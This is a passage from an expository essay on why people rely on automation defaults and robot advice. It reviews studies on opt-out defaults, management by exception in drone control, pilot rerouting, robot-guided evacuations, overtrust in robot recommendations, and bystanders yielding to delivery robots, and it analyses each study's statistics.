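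Organ donation shows how easily these cases get mixed up. In some countries people count as donors unless they opt out, and in others only if they opt in. Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues (2019), in *When and why defaults influence decisions*, report that sign-up rates approach 100% under opt-out but are only in the tens under opt-in. A well-known chart labels these figures "effective consent". Healy (2008), in *Psychology vs Organizations in Organ Procurement*, calls this misleading as the chart is popularly presented. In the opt-out countries, the figure includes everyone who has not registered an objection, even those who have never thought about it. The original comparison found a much smaller gap in actual donations, with about 16.4 donors per million people under opt-out and 14.1 under opt-in. Steffel, Williams and Tannenbaum (2020), in *Does changing defaults save lives?*, also conclude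 that donation and transplant rates are higher under opt-out, but that the default is only one of many factors.

### Why people leave defaults alone

Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three ways defaults influence choices. The first is effort, because keeping the default is easier than changing it. The second is endorsement, because people read the default as advice from whoever set it. The third is endowment, because people treat the default as a reference point and feel that any alternative means giving something up. For example, if the robot's default speed is one metre per second, a ward manager who considers slowing it down will notice the later deliveries. If the default were half that speed, the manager might instead notice the added risk of a collision when considering a faster setting.

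Defaults can affect people's choices even when changing them takes little effort. *The Limits of Defaults* (White, 2021) describes an experiment in which 82% of participants chose to be organ donors when that was the default, and 42% when it was not. They could change their answer with a mouse click, so effort can hardly explain the gap of 40 percentage points. When participants had to choose without a default, 79% chose to donate. Compared with that rate, the donor default raised donation by only 3 points, and the non-donor default lowered it by 37.

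Defaults also matter when the stakes are higher than in an online questionnaire. White cites a study of a workplace retirement plan in which 86% of new employees joined when enrollment was the default, compared with 50% when it was not.

A meta-analysis by Jachimowicz and colleagues pooled 58 datasets covering 73,675 people. On average, uptake of an option was 0.68 standard deviations higher when people had to opt out than when they had to opt in, or about 27 percentage points higher where they chose between two options. The effect varied a great deal, and was positive in 46 datasets, undetectable in ten and negative in two. Defaults had more influence when people saw them as a recommendation (endorsement) or as the status quo (endowment). They also had more influence on consumer decisions and less on environmental ones. White notes that recent research has found smaller and less consistent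 effects.

The meta-analysis left out comparisons between a default and a free choice, so the 27 points do not measure how far a default moves people from what they would choose if asked. Its search terms covered consumer, health and environmental decisions, not robots. Robot defaults are probably powerful too, because menus are tedious and the manufacturer usually knows the machine better than its owner does, but this is an inference from forms and savings plans. Deferring to a manufacturer that knows more is also often sensible, so it is not necessarily over-reliance.

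### Consent and exception

Actions, like settings, can have defaults. Under management by consent, a machine acts only after a person approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless a person objects in time, which makes going ahead the default.

The rescue interface from the first section uses both management by exception and management by consent. The mission goes ahead unless the operator pauses or stops it, which is management by exception, while a request to confirm a possible victim is management by consent. Objecting can disrupt the mission. According to Fabian and von Stryk, an operator has to halt it before making a change that the current behaviour does not support.

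Mitchell, Cummings and Sheridan (2005), in *Mitigation of Human Supervisory Control Wait Times through Automation Strategies*, tested management by exception, in which the automation acts unless the operator objects. Each participant directed four simulated armed drones that had to destroy targets within fixed time windows while new orders changed the plan. One version of the display listed the schedule as text, another drew it as a timeline, and a third added warnings of busy periods and recommended delaying particular targets. In these three versions, the operator had to give the command to arm and fire, whereas the fourth used management by exception.

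With management by exception, the total time during which at least one drone needed the operator's attention was shorter than with any of the other three displays, although only one of the three differences was statistically significant at the 5% level. Management by exception also had the best results on several other measures, but its drones mistakenly destroyed a larger number of friendly targets.

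One likely reason is that an order to spare a target already on the schedule could arrive during the mission. With the other displays, an operator who missed or forgot the order still had to press a button to make the mistake, but under management by exception the strike could go ahead if the operator did nothing. Mitchell and colleagues class these strikes as errors of commission, although the operator's part could look just like an omission.

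The experiment had only 12 participants, three for each display, so the results are suggestive at best. The displays also differed in other ways, so it did not cleanly compare management by consent with management by exception. The overall performance score combined targets hit with penalties for mistakes, including friendly targets destroyed, so how well management by exception scores depends on how heavily the designer weighs the loss of a friendly target against successful strikes.

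The trade-off is easier to see in the terms of the checking threshold. As before, let *p* be the probability that the machine is wrong and *L* the loss from an error that gets through. Let *d*₁ be the chance that the operator catches an error under consent, *d*₂ the chance under exception, and *w* the average time lost waiting for approval. Consent is worth the wait when

*p* × (*d*₁ − *d*₂) × *L* > *w*.

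Suppose a victim detector is wrong on 2% of its marks, and each mistake that operators miss causes a 500-second detour. If operators catch 80% of errors when they have to approve each mark and 30% when marks go out automatically, requiring approval saves an average of 5 seconds per mark, which would not justify a 20-second wait. If each missed mistake causes a 50,000-second delay instead, requiring approval saves an average of 500 seconds per mark, far more than the wait.

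These numbers are hypothetical, and the result depends mostly on the gap between *d*₁ and *d*₂. If an operator approves everything without looking, *d*₁ is close to zero, and consent adds a delay but catches nothing. The formula also treats waiting only as lost time, which is reasonable for a robot parked in a corridor but not for a drone running out of fuel.

### When the computer's plan comes first

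A plan can act like a default even if somebody has to select it. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994), in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning*, asked 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying experience, to reroute simulated flights around storms. Ten could only sketch routes on a map, and the computer worked out details such as fuel and arrival time. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The remaining ten had both tools, and the computer also showed them a suggested route as soon as each case began.

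In one case, a flight from Cheyenne to San Antonio, the researchers arranged for the computer to suggest a poor route. It treated the weather forecast as certain, so it proposed an eastern route between two severe storms that might merge. Four of the ten pilots who saw this route at the start chose it, as did three of those who could ask for a route and one of those who could only sketch routes. Layton and colleagues emphasize the 40%, but with groups this small, chance alone would produce a gap as large as four against one about three times in ten.

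The pilots' behaviour before choosing is more informative than the percentages. Nine of the ten who saw the computer's route at the start worked out routes in more than one general direction, compared with five of the ten who could only sketch, so they were not accepting the suggestion blindly. Several drew up a western route and rejected it only because the forecast showed moderate turbulence in its last third. They then went back to the eastern route without considering how uncertain the forecast was there. One of them said afterwards that he would prefer the western route.

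The eastern route was a recommendation, not a default, since a pilot who did nothing would have stayed on the original flight plan. But these pilots were left with the eastern route once they had found a fault with the alternative, and they examined it less critically. They did search for themselves but compared the routes unevenly, which looks different from automation bias. Layton and colleagues argue that "overreliance" is too shallow a label to explain such behaviour or guide a designer.

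Another case suggests why sketching might help. All 30 pilots flew north of a storm, but 18 of the 20 who could get a route from the computer took its suggestion, which passed close to the storm. Of the ten who could only sketch, two chose the same route and six kept further away. The sketchers had to build their routes one leg at a time, and at one junction this made them zoom in and see how close the storm would be. Most of the others looked at the whole route on a national map and thought it was fine. All the routes chosen in this case were in fact reasonable.

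Sketching had drawbacks too. In a third case, four of the ten sketchers went south of a storm into headwinds, which took about eight minutes longer and used 3% more fuel than going north. Three of the sketchers had not looked at the wind display. Of the 20 pilots with access to the computer's routes, 19 went north. In the San Antonio case, the one sketcher who chose the poor eastern route came up with it himself.

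Smith et al. (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, report on 27 airline dispatchers and 30 pilots (probably the same pilots). They conclude that a suggestion that arrives early in a person's own thinking affects both how they assess the situation and which option they choose. If so, looking at the alternatives later may not undo its influence, because the person already sees them in light of the suggestion.

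### Ranked lists and queues

Layton and colleagues proposed that the computer could show the best route on each side of a storm instead of a single route. They also warned that people might fixate on the listed routes and miss a better one. Similarly, a rescue operator who carefully compares the pictures on a list of possible victims may still miss a person the detector did not mark.

An item's position in a list can also influence an operator's choice, but the meaning of first place depends on how the list is ordered. The rescue interface lists the robot's available actions alphabetically, and operators can drag the ones they need into folders. Operators wouldn't take this order as advice about what to do first. A list of possible victims ranked by the detector's confidence does suggest where to start, and starting at the top is usually sensible. In a queue ordered by time of arrival, the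 first item is the oldest, and an operator who treats it as the most urgent has misread the list.

For this reason, the share of operators who pick the first item says as little about over-reliance as an acceptance rate does. To isolate the effect of position, researchers would have to move the same item and compare

*P*(chooses item | item is first) − *P*(chooses item | item is lower down).

Suppose 80 of 100 operators send the team first to the place shown in the picture at the top of a list. If 60 of 100 still choose that picture when it is third, its position accounts for 20 of the 80 choices, and the picture itself probably accounts for the other 60.

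None of the experiments described here reordered a list in this way, so they cannot show how often robot operators take the first item, how far down they read, or how often a different order would change their choice. Web search is an imperfect source of evidence on how operators use ranked lists, because someone who clicks on a poor search result can go back in a second, while a robot on the wrong floor may need ten minutes to return. The longer delay should make operators read further, unless they are under so much time pressure that they read less.

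Reading only part of a list can be reasonable. If each picture takes 5 seconds to inspect and a better first destination would save 200 seconds, the next picture is worth opening as long as it has more than a 2.5% chance of being better. In a well-ordered list, that chance falls as the operator goes down.

In the drone experiment, Mitchell and colleagues separated how long drones waited while the operator dealt with another drone from how long they waited because the operator had not realised they needed attention. Waiting in the queue made up only 5% of the total in the quieter mission and 11% in the busier one, while unnoticed needs made up 63% and 72%. In a system like this, ordering the known requests better would address only a small part of the delay.

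### Schedules for several vehicles

An automated schedule combines a default with a recommendation, because the vehicles follow it unless the operator changes it, and the software may also propose changes. In the drone experiment, the third display highlighted periods when several drones would need attention at once and recommended delaying a target. Following the advice always removed that clash but sometimes created another. Operators with this display requested more delays than the others, although the difference was only marginally significant. In the busier mission, they performed worse than those who had management by exception.

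Mitchell and colleagues blame the way this display showed the future. Operators tried to perfect the schedule for all four drones at once instead of dealing with the next few minutes, and became overwhelmed. The feature was meant to spread out the work but seems to have added to it. The number of requests does not show how often operators accepted the software's recommendations, because they could also ask for delays it had not recommended. Willingness to change the schedule does not prove good judgement either, since some of these operators might have done better to leave it alone.

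Ruff and Calhoun (2013), in *Human Supervision of Multiple Autonomous Vehicles*, summarise several experiments in which people planned routes for simulated drones. In one, planning took longer with high automation than with less, because participants spent time checking the suggestions of a route planner they knew was imperfect. Here too people were not complacent, but we cannot tell from the extra time alone whether they kept the right routes and changed the wrong ones.

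In another of these experiments, participants assigned new tasks to the drones and then rerouted them. They completed both steps faster when the steps had similar levels of automation than when one was highly automated and the other was not. In a busier follow-up, Ruff and Calhoun found evidence of mode errors, in which people act on a false belief about what the automation is set to do. An operator who thinks the machine has handled the routes will not object to a missing one. That operator has not really accepted the default, because they are mistaken about what it is.

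### Settings left as they were

Mode errors are a particular risk with a robot's starting level of autonomy. To help prevent them, the rescue interface changes the colour scheme of the whole screen between autonomous driving, remote control and other modes. Other settings are harder to notice. The interface opens on a tab of actions, while a separate settings tab shows ordinary users only the parameters that an advanced user or developer has selected for them. If a setting is not on that tab, an ordinary user's failure to change it is no evidence of what they think about it.

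The closest experiment on how people use a robot's options is *Levels of Automation for a Mobile Robot Teleoperated by a Caregiver*, by Olatunji, Kiselev and colleagues (2021). Twenty people, 18 of them affiliated with a university, played a caregiver visiting an older person's home through a wheeled robot with a camera and screen. Another robot stood in for the older person. Participants could either steer the robot themselves, while it slowed down near obstacles, or choose a destination and let it navigate there itself.

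Each mode offered more than one control. For steering, the designers intended people to use a pointer on the video picture, which gave precise control over speed and turning, and included arrow buttons mainly as a fallback. About four participants stuck to the arrows. In the autonomous mode, only five actively used a map that let them send the robot to any accessible spot. Olatunji and colleagues describe this as satisficing, or settling for an option that is good enough. The arrows were not the default, so familiarity can apparently keep people from exploring alternatives much as a default does.

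Participants were more willing to change the level of autonomy. In the trials that began in autonomous mode, 12 of the 20 switched to steering, nine during a complex inspection of the home and three during a simpler visit. Some switched because the robot was stuck, others because they did not know what it was doing or feared a collision. Switching took a single click on the video picture. This suggests that people will abandon a starting mode when it visibly fails and the alternative is easy to select. However, the trials did not measure the default effect, because the researchers assigned the starting mode and guided participants to use it, and no group began the same task in a different mode with equal freedom to switch.

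It is also unclear which mode people should have used. Olatunji and colleagues conclude that autonomy improved performance in the simple task and steering improved it in the complex one. That matches how participants rated themselves, but the completion counts differ slightly in the opposite direction. Nineteen participants completed the simple task by steering and 17 with autonomy, while 10 completed the complex task by steering and 11 with autonomy. Autonomy did reduce the mental effort that participants reported in the simple task, from 2.0 to 1.5 on a five-point scale, but it made almost no difference in the complex task.

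The argument about speed limits and the factory settings of household and care robots rests on analogy, because none of the studies described here sold or lent people the same robot with different settings and counted how many changed them. Such an experiment would not be difficult, but it would need a third group who had to choose a setting before the robot would start, since the organ donation results show how misleading it can be to compare only two defaults.

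### A good default on a bad day

An operator might send an inspection robot round a factory every morning on its default route. The route is fine for a year, but one morning it leads into a corridor closed for repairs, and the robot is stuck there for an hour. The operator could have learned of the closure beforehand by comparing the route with the maintenance notices, which takes 30 seconds.

The operator was right not to check the route, even on the day it was wrong, and skipping the check is not evidence of complacency. The check takes 30 seconds a day. If the route is wrong one day in 365 and the comparison would catch nine in ten such errors, checking saves about 9 seconds a day on average. Errors may be more common than that, because a clean record of 364 days is also compatible with about three bad days a year. Even at that rate, the check would save only about 27 seconds a day.

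With higher stakes, skipping the check would be a mistake for the whole year. If the route is wrong one day in 365, a daily check is worthwhile once a wrong route wastes more than about 3.4 hours. If the robot could injure a repair worker, the operator should have looked every morning, and was over-relying on the default even on the days when nothing happened.

Whether skipping the check counts as over-reliance also depends on what the operator knew that morning. If an email about the repairs had arrived the day before, the chance of a wrong route might have been one in two instead of one in 365. The check would then save 27 minutes on average, and skipping it would be over-reliance even if the only risk was an hour's delay. An operator who skipped the check with no email and no other reason to expect repairs had much weaker evidence of a problem.

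Some defaults go wrong and stay wrong, for example because a new wall makes the route ten minutes longer every day. Occasional checks make more sense for these. If such a change happens about once a year and nobody would otherwise notice, checking every *T* days costs *c*/*T* per day in effort and about *λ* × *l* × *T*/2 in undetected losses, where *c* is the time a check takes, *λ* is the daily chance of a change and *l* is the loss for each day it goes unnoticed. The total is lowest when

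*T* = √(2*c* / (*λ* × *l*)).

With a 30-second check and a loss of 600 seconds a day, the formula recommends checking about every six days. An operator who had not looked at the route for a year would have been complacent about this kind of fault, but one who checked it every sixth day, as recommended, would still miss a one-day closure five times out of six.

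## Ordinary people following a robot's advice

An operator usually has some training on a machine and a display to check it against. Someone following a robot through an unfamiliar building may have neither, and has to judge the robot's advice mostly by how it has behaved in the past few minutes.

### A robot guide in a smoky corridor

Paul Robinette and colleagues staged an emergency to find out whether people would follow a robot that had already made mistakes. Georgia Tech's *In Emergencies, Should You Trust a Robot?* (2016) describes the set-up. The volunteers, mostly college students, did not know the purpose of the research. Each followed a brightly coloured robot labelled "Emergency Guide Robot" to a conference room, where they filled in a survey and read a magazine article with the door closed. A hidden researcher controlled the robot. For some volunteers, the robot went into the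 wrong room and travelled in a circle twice before reaching the right one.

In an experiment reported in *Overtrust of robots in emergency evacuation scenarios* (2016), researchers filled a hallway with artificial smoke, which set off an alarm. When the volunteers opened the door to the hallway, they saw the smoke and a robot lit with bright red lights, pointing its arms towards an exit at the back of the building. They had come in through a different doorway, marked with exit signs. All 26 participants followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly just minutes before.

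All thirteen volunteers followed the robot, but a group that small could still come from a population in which one person in five would ignore it. It is also unclear whether following it was a mistake, since the robot pointed to an exit and there was smoke in the hallway the volunteers had come through. The experiment is better evidence of compliance than of over-reliance. Georgia Tech notes that people in emergencies sometimes ignore nearby exits in favour of the entrance they know, so probably few of these volunteers would have gone to the back of the building without the robot.

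Some smaller follow-up trials come closer to over-reliance. In one, the robot stopped on the way to the conference room, and an experimenter told the volunteer that it had broken down. In another, the robot pointed during the emergency to a dark room with no visible exit, and most people still did not leave by the way they had come in. These volunteers had clear evidence against the robot and knew another way out, so checking would have taken almost no effort. R&D World's *Would You Trust a Robot in a Burning Building?* (2016) gives Robinette's totals for all 42 volunteers: 37 followed the robot's instructions, two waited beside it and three left by the marked exit. If the 42 include the original 26, then 11 of the other 16 followed the robot, two waited and three left.

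Later work suggests that the high rate of following was not a fluke. Nayyar, Paik and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Evacuee Behavior during a Robot-Guided Evacuation*, set off a smoke alarm during an experiment without warning the participants, and a robot offered to lead them to a distant, less familiar exit. They ran 112 people through several versions and report that 95.28% followed. (No whole number of people out of 112 gives that percentage, but 101 out of 106 does, so it probably leaves a few participants out.)

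Other researchers have found much lower rates. Wagner's *Robot-Guided Evacuation as a Paradigm for Human-Robot Interaction Research* mentions a 2015 test by Boukas and colleagues in which a physical robot got only about 12% of evacuees to follow it. The difference may be partly because a robot that waits outside one person's door is hard to miss.

### The same idea on a screen

In online evacuation simulations, people were much less likely to follow a robot that had earlier made a mistake. For *Timing is Key for Robot Trust Repair*, Robinette, Howard and Wagner (2015) built a virtual office in which a robot led participants to a meeting room, either directly or by a detour through and around another room. A message then announced a fire alarm, and participants had 30 seconds to get out. The robot pointed to an unmarked exit, while a clearly visible sign pointed to another about as far away.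 Of the participants the robot had led directly, 71% followed it, compared with 24% of those it had taken on the detour.

*Effect of Robot Performance on Human–Robot Trust in Time-Critical Situations* (Robinette, Howard and Wagner, 2017) used virtual mazes. Participants went through two mazes and chose before each one whether to have a robot guide. In one experiment, they could lose a bonus of up to a dollar per maze if they were slow. In the other, the researchers asked them to act as they would in a real emergency and told them they would "survive" only if they got out in time. The poorly performing robots either took a roundabout route or led people to a dead end and stopped, and the type of failure made almost no difference to the results.

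| Setting | Followed or chose the robot after good guidance | Followed or chose it after poor guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Real building with smoke | 13 of 13 | 13 of 13 |
| Virtual office fire | 71% of 56 | 24% of 58 |
| Maze, "survival" at stake | 29 of 30 | 31 of 60 |
| Maze, money at stake | 25 of 30 | 42 of 60 |

The maze figures cover only people who had chosen the robot in the first round. In the money version, 42 of the 60 people who had used a poor robot chose it again, but only 24 of the 60 said they trusted it. Some explained that they were curious, that a bad guide was better than none, or that it might do better this time. Choosing the robot again was not obviously foolish, because these people were in a new maze and did not know a way out, whereas the volunteers in the real building did.

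The gap between 13 out of 13 in the building and 24% in the virtual office is too large to be plausibly due to chance, but it could have many other causes. The building had a physical robot, real but harmless smoke, and researchers who were responsible for everyone's safety. Wagner argues that results from simulated evacuations need support from experiments with real robots in real places, because people under threat may be tense, confused and less inclined to consider how well a robot has performed. This is a reasonable warning about the online results, and it also applies to some extent to the staged fire, since nobody knows how many of the volunteers believed the fire was real.

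The virtual office experiment also tested whether a robot could get people to follow it again after the detour. An apology or a promise to do better made no detectable difference when it came straight after the mistake. When the robot said the same thing during the emergency, people followed it about as often as they followed a robot that had made no mistake. The message "This exit is closer" had the same effect, although the two exits were about equally far away. Participants did not try to check the claim.

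These messages may be less effective than they appear. The researchers excluded participants who could not correctly identify the robot's message afterwards, but this would not have removed inattentive people from the groups that received no message. The evidence on timing is stronger for promises than for apologies, since early and late apologies did not differ significantly.

### When the robot disagrees

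In an evacuation, people may follow a robot before they have made up their own minds. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, instead asked people for their own judgement before a robot responded. In a simulated drone mission, participants saw eight images for 0.65 seconds each, four marked as enemies and four as civilian allies. One image then reappeared without its mark, and participants had to remember whether it had been marked as an enemy or an ally. The robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants answered again before deciding whether to fire a missile. They did this 12 times and never learned whether they had been right.

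To make the imaginary decisions feel serious, the researchers showed participants pictures of civilians, including children, and of the devastation after a drone strike, according to UC Merced's *Study* (2024). When the robot introduced itself, it said it could process images but could make mistakes, and stressed that the final decision was the participant's.

In the first experiment, 135 people from a university sample worked with a life-sized humanoid robot that was either in the room or projected on a screen. They reversed their identification 58.3% of the time when the robot disagreed and almost never when it agreed. Their first answers were right 72.1% of the time, but their accuracy fell to 53.8% after the robot disagreed. In the second experiment, 423 people online reversed their identification 67.3% of the time when the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%.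 In both experiments, people who changed their answers after a disagreement had been less confident in their first answers than people who kept them.

A humanlike body made very little difference. In the first experiment, the robot's physical presence did not matter. The second compared an animated humanoid, a camera-equipped machine that spoke the same lines, and a similar machine that gave its verdicts in a text box. Participants reversed their answers in 67.9%, 68.9% and 65.1% of disagreements respectively. The slightly higher rates with the two speaking machines seem to come from the conversation, since the one without a human shape was at least as persuasive as the humanoid.

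It is tempting to call all these reversals over-reliance, but whether it makes sense to give way depends on what a person believes about the robot. Let *a* be the probability that the person is right and *r* the probability that the robot is right, and suppose that their errors are independent. There are only two possible answers, so when they disagree exactly one of them is right. The probability that it is the robot is

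*r*(1 − *a*) / [*r*(1 − *a*) + *a*(1 − *r*)].

When a person and a robot disagree, the robot is more likely to be right whenever its accuracy, *r*, is greater than the person's, *a*. With *a* at 0.72, a robot that was right 90% of the time would be right in about 78% of disagreements, and people should defer to it. A robot that answered at random would be right in only 28% of them. Participants in the second experiment rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.78 out of 5 on average and their own at 2.85, and anyone who believed the robot was better had good reason to defer to it.

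"Over-trust" is the right word because the participants' mistake was in what they believed. They also had little chance to discover it. They received no feedback, so their main clue was how often the robot disagreed with them. A 90% accurate robot would disagree with a 72% accurate person in about a third of trials, while a robot answering at random would disagree in half. But over 12 trials, the accurate robot would still disagree at least six times in about one case out of six. The participants' only other evidence was their memory of a briefly shown image.

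That memory helped participants in the first experiment tell their correct answers from their wrong ones, but not well enough to offset the harm from following the robot. If first answers were equally accurate whether or not the robot then disagreed, the figures imply that participants reversed about 53% of their correct answers and 72% of their wrong ones. The same calculation for the second experiment gives 70% and 62%, which conflicts with the report by Holbrook and colleagues that participants in that experiment were also less likely to reverse correct answers. The published figures may not all cover the same trials.

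Wang, Calvo-Barajas and colleagues (2025) studied a case closer to ordinary life in *Who Should I Believe?*, although the decision was again imaginary. Participants watched a video, filmed from a fictional user's point of view, in which a family healthcare robot said that it was 4 pm and time for the user's medication. The user remembered the time as 5 pm. The researchers asked participants what they would do in the user's place. Of the 166 who chose one of the two times, 113 (68%) chose the robot's.

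In half of the videos, the robot explained the discrepancy with records showing that someone had changed the schedule through a shared family account. With this explanation, 52 of 83 people chose the robot's time, compared with 61 of 83 without it. The difference is not statistically significant, but the study was too small to rule out an important effect. The data are compatible with anything from a 25-percentage-point reduction to a small increase in the share of people choosing the robot's time.

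The explanation did change what people thought had happened. Without it, half blamed the user, most often for misremembering or forgetting a change. With it, 22% did, and 35% thought someone else had altered the robot's information. Among people who blamed the user, 87% chose the robot's time, compared with 46% of those who blamed the robot and 34% of those who suspected another person.

Wang and colleagues interpret the overall result as a tendency to over-trust the robot. But the video did not show which time was correct, and a stored schedule is often more reliable than memory. Better evidence of over-trust comes from the 28 people who blamed the robot or someone's interference with it but still chose its time, though some of them may have reasoned that taking a pill an hour early would do no harm.

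### Authority or expertise

People might follow a robot because it seems to be in charge, or because they think it knows better. The Georgia Tech researchers suggested that their robot may have become an "authority figure" under the time pressure of the emergency. This is plausible, since the robot had an official-sounding title on its side and lit up when the alarm sounded. Testing this would require changing the robot's apparent rank, for example by removing the title, without changing how much it seemed to know, which none of the experiments described here did.

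There is more evidence that people followed the robot because they had confidence in it. A column in Communications of the ACM, co-written by two of the evacuation researchers, reports that most participants said afterwards that they had followed the robot because they felt it knew more than they did, or because it would not or could not be programmed to lead people astray, this second reason being a belief about the people who built it.

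Holbrook and colleagues tried to separate confidence in the robot's ability from conformity, where people go along with others regardless of who is right. Participants who rated the robot as more intelligent were more likely to reverse their answers when it disagreed, and the researchers concluded that belief in its competence was at least part of the reason. This is suggestive, but participants rated the robot after the mission, when those who had repeatedly given way to it had a motive to describe it as intelligent.

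People who trust a machine's knowledge do not always trust its moral judgement. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of ethical decisions in a military setting, participants received advice from either a robot or a human. Those advised by the robot often questioned whether a computer program could understand morality. One wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of them reported following the advice blindly, and those who agreed with it gave their own reasons, such as fewer deaths.

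These participants resisted the robot's authority, but their written reasons do not prove that its advice had no influence, because people can be swayed by a suggestion and then sincerely credit their own reasoning. In the drone experiments, by contrast, Holbrook's participants deferred to a robot about what had appeared in a picture, which a machine with a camera might well identify better than they could. There is less reason to expect a robot to be an expert on which lives to save.

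### Warmth and effort

People may also follow a robot because they like it. Manor, Cohen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Cognitive Trust in HRI* with 80 students and a robot dog that a hidden researcher controlled. Each student and the dog took turns searching an outdoor area for cubes that helped decipher a code. The competent dog found useful cubes, while the incompetent dog found only one useful cube and otherwise failed or chose useless ones. The attentive dog followed the student around, did a "happy dance" when the student found a useful cube and lowered its head when the cube was useless. The inattentive dog kept its distance and did not react.

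The students then solved nine visual puzzles, each with four possible answers. They had to wait for the dog to stand beside its recommended answer before giving their own. The researchers had told them that the dog was still learning and might make mistakes, and it gave wrong answers to five of the puzzles. Students copied these wrong answers less often if the dog they had worked with earlier had been both incompetent and inattentive. The other three groups copied them about equally often.

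Attentiveness seemed to make up for poor performance. The result is fragile, because there were only about 20 students per group and the key comparison was right at the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.05). Some of the apparent copying may also have been coincidence. The students gave no answer before they saw the dog's, so some would have made the same mistake without it, and someone guessing at random would match its wrong answer a quarter of the time. Such coincidences should be about equally common in all four groups, so they do not explain the difference between them.

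Interviews suggest that warmth worked partly by making the dog seem more capable. One student who had worked with the incompetent but attentive dog said its ability to sense her showed how sophisticated it was. Others empathized with a partner that made mistakes as they did. If people take attentiveness as a sign of intelligence, the machine's warmth and people's confidence in it are not entirely separate explanations.

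People can also be reluctant to refuse a robot that shows emotion, whatever they think of its abilities. Robohub describes an experiment with BERT2, a humanoid assistant at the University of Bristol that displayed humanlike emotion when an egg dropped. Many participants later hesitated to say no to it, apparently because they expected it to show distress again. One complained of emotional blackmail, and another lied to the robot.

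Other evidence for warmth is weaker. Half of the participants in the medication study saw a robot that greeted the user, recalled earlier conversations and showed empathy. Of these, 74% chose its time, compared with 62% of those who saw a more businesslike robot, but the difference was not statistically significant. Warmth may have less effect when people watch a video of a robot talking to somebody else than when a robot walks beside them.

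Wang and colleagues explain their result differently, suggesting that people are mentally lazy and find it easier to go along with an automated system. Their study did not test this. Choosing either 4 pm or 5 pm took one click, and participants could not look up the right answer, so nobody could save effort by skipping a check. The maze experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues are better evidence that effort matters because they varied how hard it was to check an answer, but the adviser was software on a screen, not a robot.

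*The Development of Overtrust* did let people check on a robot, though in an imagined situation. Participants pictured themselves on holiday while a robot at home fed their cat. They could call to make sure the feeding had worked, but they would then miss something more enjoyable, such as a jungle trip. The robot failed after several successful feedings, and the researchers counted any decision not to call as overtrust. By the standard of the checking threshold, skipping the call isn't necessarily overtrust. Whether to give up the trip depends on how likely the robot is to fail and how long the cat can go without food, and the stakes are high for a cat alone in a flat.

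Saving effort does not convincingly explain why the volunteers followed the robot in the staged fire. They had come in through an exit a few minutes earlier, so they did not have to search for one. Following the robot saved them little work, though it may have spared them a decision.

### Trust in the experimenter

The volunteers in the building may have followed the robot because they trusted the researchers to keep them safe. The Christian Science Monitor's *Why do people trust robot rescuers more than humans?* lists several explanations the researchers considered. The volunteers may have known they were in no real danger, wanted to be polite, or thought they had to follow the robot to complete the experiment.

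The column in Communications of the ACM defines overtrust as underestimating the chance that a robot will make a mistake (*p* in the checking threshold), the loss if it does (*L*), or both. Confidence in the robot lowers a person's estimate of *p*, while confidence in the experimenter lowers the estimate of *L*, because volunteers assume a university would not knowingly expose them to a fire. That assumption is usually correct in a laboratory, so acting on it is not overtrust.

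This explanation fits the follow-up trials well, since people who feared for their lives seem unlikely to follow a robot that a researcher had just declared broken, or to stand next to one and wait. It may also help explain why people online behaved differently. They were just as safe, but they had no researcher to oblige and no physical robot to be polite to, and the goal of their game was to escape. However, the difference could also arise because a real robot is more persuasive than a virtual one, or because real smoke makes it harder to think.

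Trust in the experimenter is also a problem for the best-known study of odd requests from robots. *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) compared a home robot that behaved correctly with one that made errors, and had both make unusual requests. According to the University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future*, 40 people took part in the university's "robot house". Among other things, the robot asked them to water a plant with orange juice, throw away a stack of unopened letters and log in to a laptop that needed a password. The errors affected what participants thought of the robot, but the university reports that the vast majority did as it asked.

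Participants may have had a sensible reason to pour juice over a stranger's plant when the robot told them to. The plant, the letters and the laptop were in a house run by researchers who had invited them to interact with the robot, so they could naturally have assumed that the researchers had planned the requests and would deal with any damage. The study therefore shows that people will go along with a visibly faulty robot in a laboratory, but it is much weaker evidence of whether they would throw away their own post.

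Asking people why they complied does not establish whether they did so because they trusted the robot. Weerawardhana, Akintunde and colleagues (2024) point out that researchers often use compliance as a measure of trust, and that participants typically agree, when asked, that they complied because they trusted the system. But agreeing with a researcher's suggestion is itself a kind of compliance. Researchers would get more convincing evidence by staging a fire and then, before mentioning the robot, asking volunteers whether they had believed the fire was real. They could then compare those who had with those who had not.

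Studying people who have not volunteered for anything is better still. The column in Communications of the ACM describes an experiment in which Booth and colleagues sent a robot to the locked door of a student dormitory, where it asked passers-by to let it in. Groups did so about 70% of the time, and individuals about 80% of the time when it was carrying food. Trust in an experimenter cannot explain this, but courtesy might, since many people would hold a door for somebody delivering food. Fifteen participants suspected that the robot might be a bomb threat, and 13 of them let it in anyway, so a belief that the robot was safe cannot explain their decision.

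## Giving way to robots that claim priority

Some robots only need bystanders to make room. A delivery robot may ask people to step aside, sound a horn, or keep rolling forward until they move. These are all priority requests, and bystanders often grant them. That alone does not show that they trust the robot too much, since people also make way for strangers, prams and reversing lorries.

### Four reasons for stepping aside

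A delivery robot and a woman carrying shopping may reach a lift at the same moment. If the robot says its order is urgent and she lets it go first, she could have several reasons. It is over-trust if she wrongly believes the order is urgent. It is courtesy if she would do the same for a human courier, as a small favour she feels free to refuse. It is caution if she does not want to squeeze past a heavy machine whose next move she can't predict. It is submission if she thinks she ought to go first but feels that the robot is entitled to give her orders, or that she has no real choice.

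All four cases look the same to an observer, so researchers have to change the situation and see whether people still give way to tell the cases apart.

| Reason | What to look for |
|---|---|
| Over-trust | People stop giving way once they learn that the robot's claim is false, for example from a screen showing that the order is not due for an hour |
| Courtesy | People give way about as often to a human who makes the same request, and less often as the favour becomes more costly |
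| Caution | People give way even if the robot asks for nothing, and more often if it is heavy, fast or known not to stop |
| Submission | People give way more often to a command or a sign of rank, even when they think their own claim is stronger |

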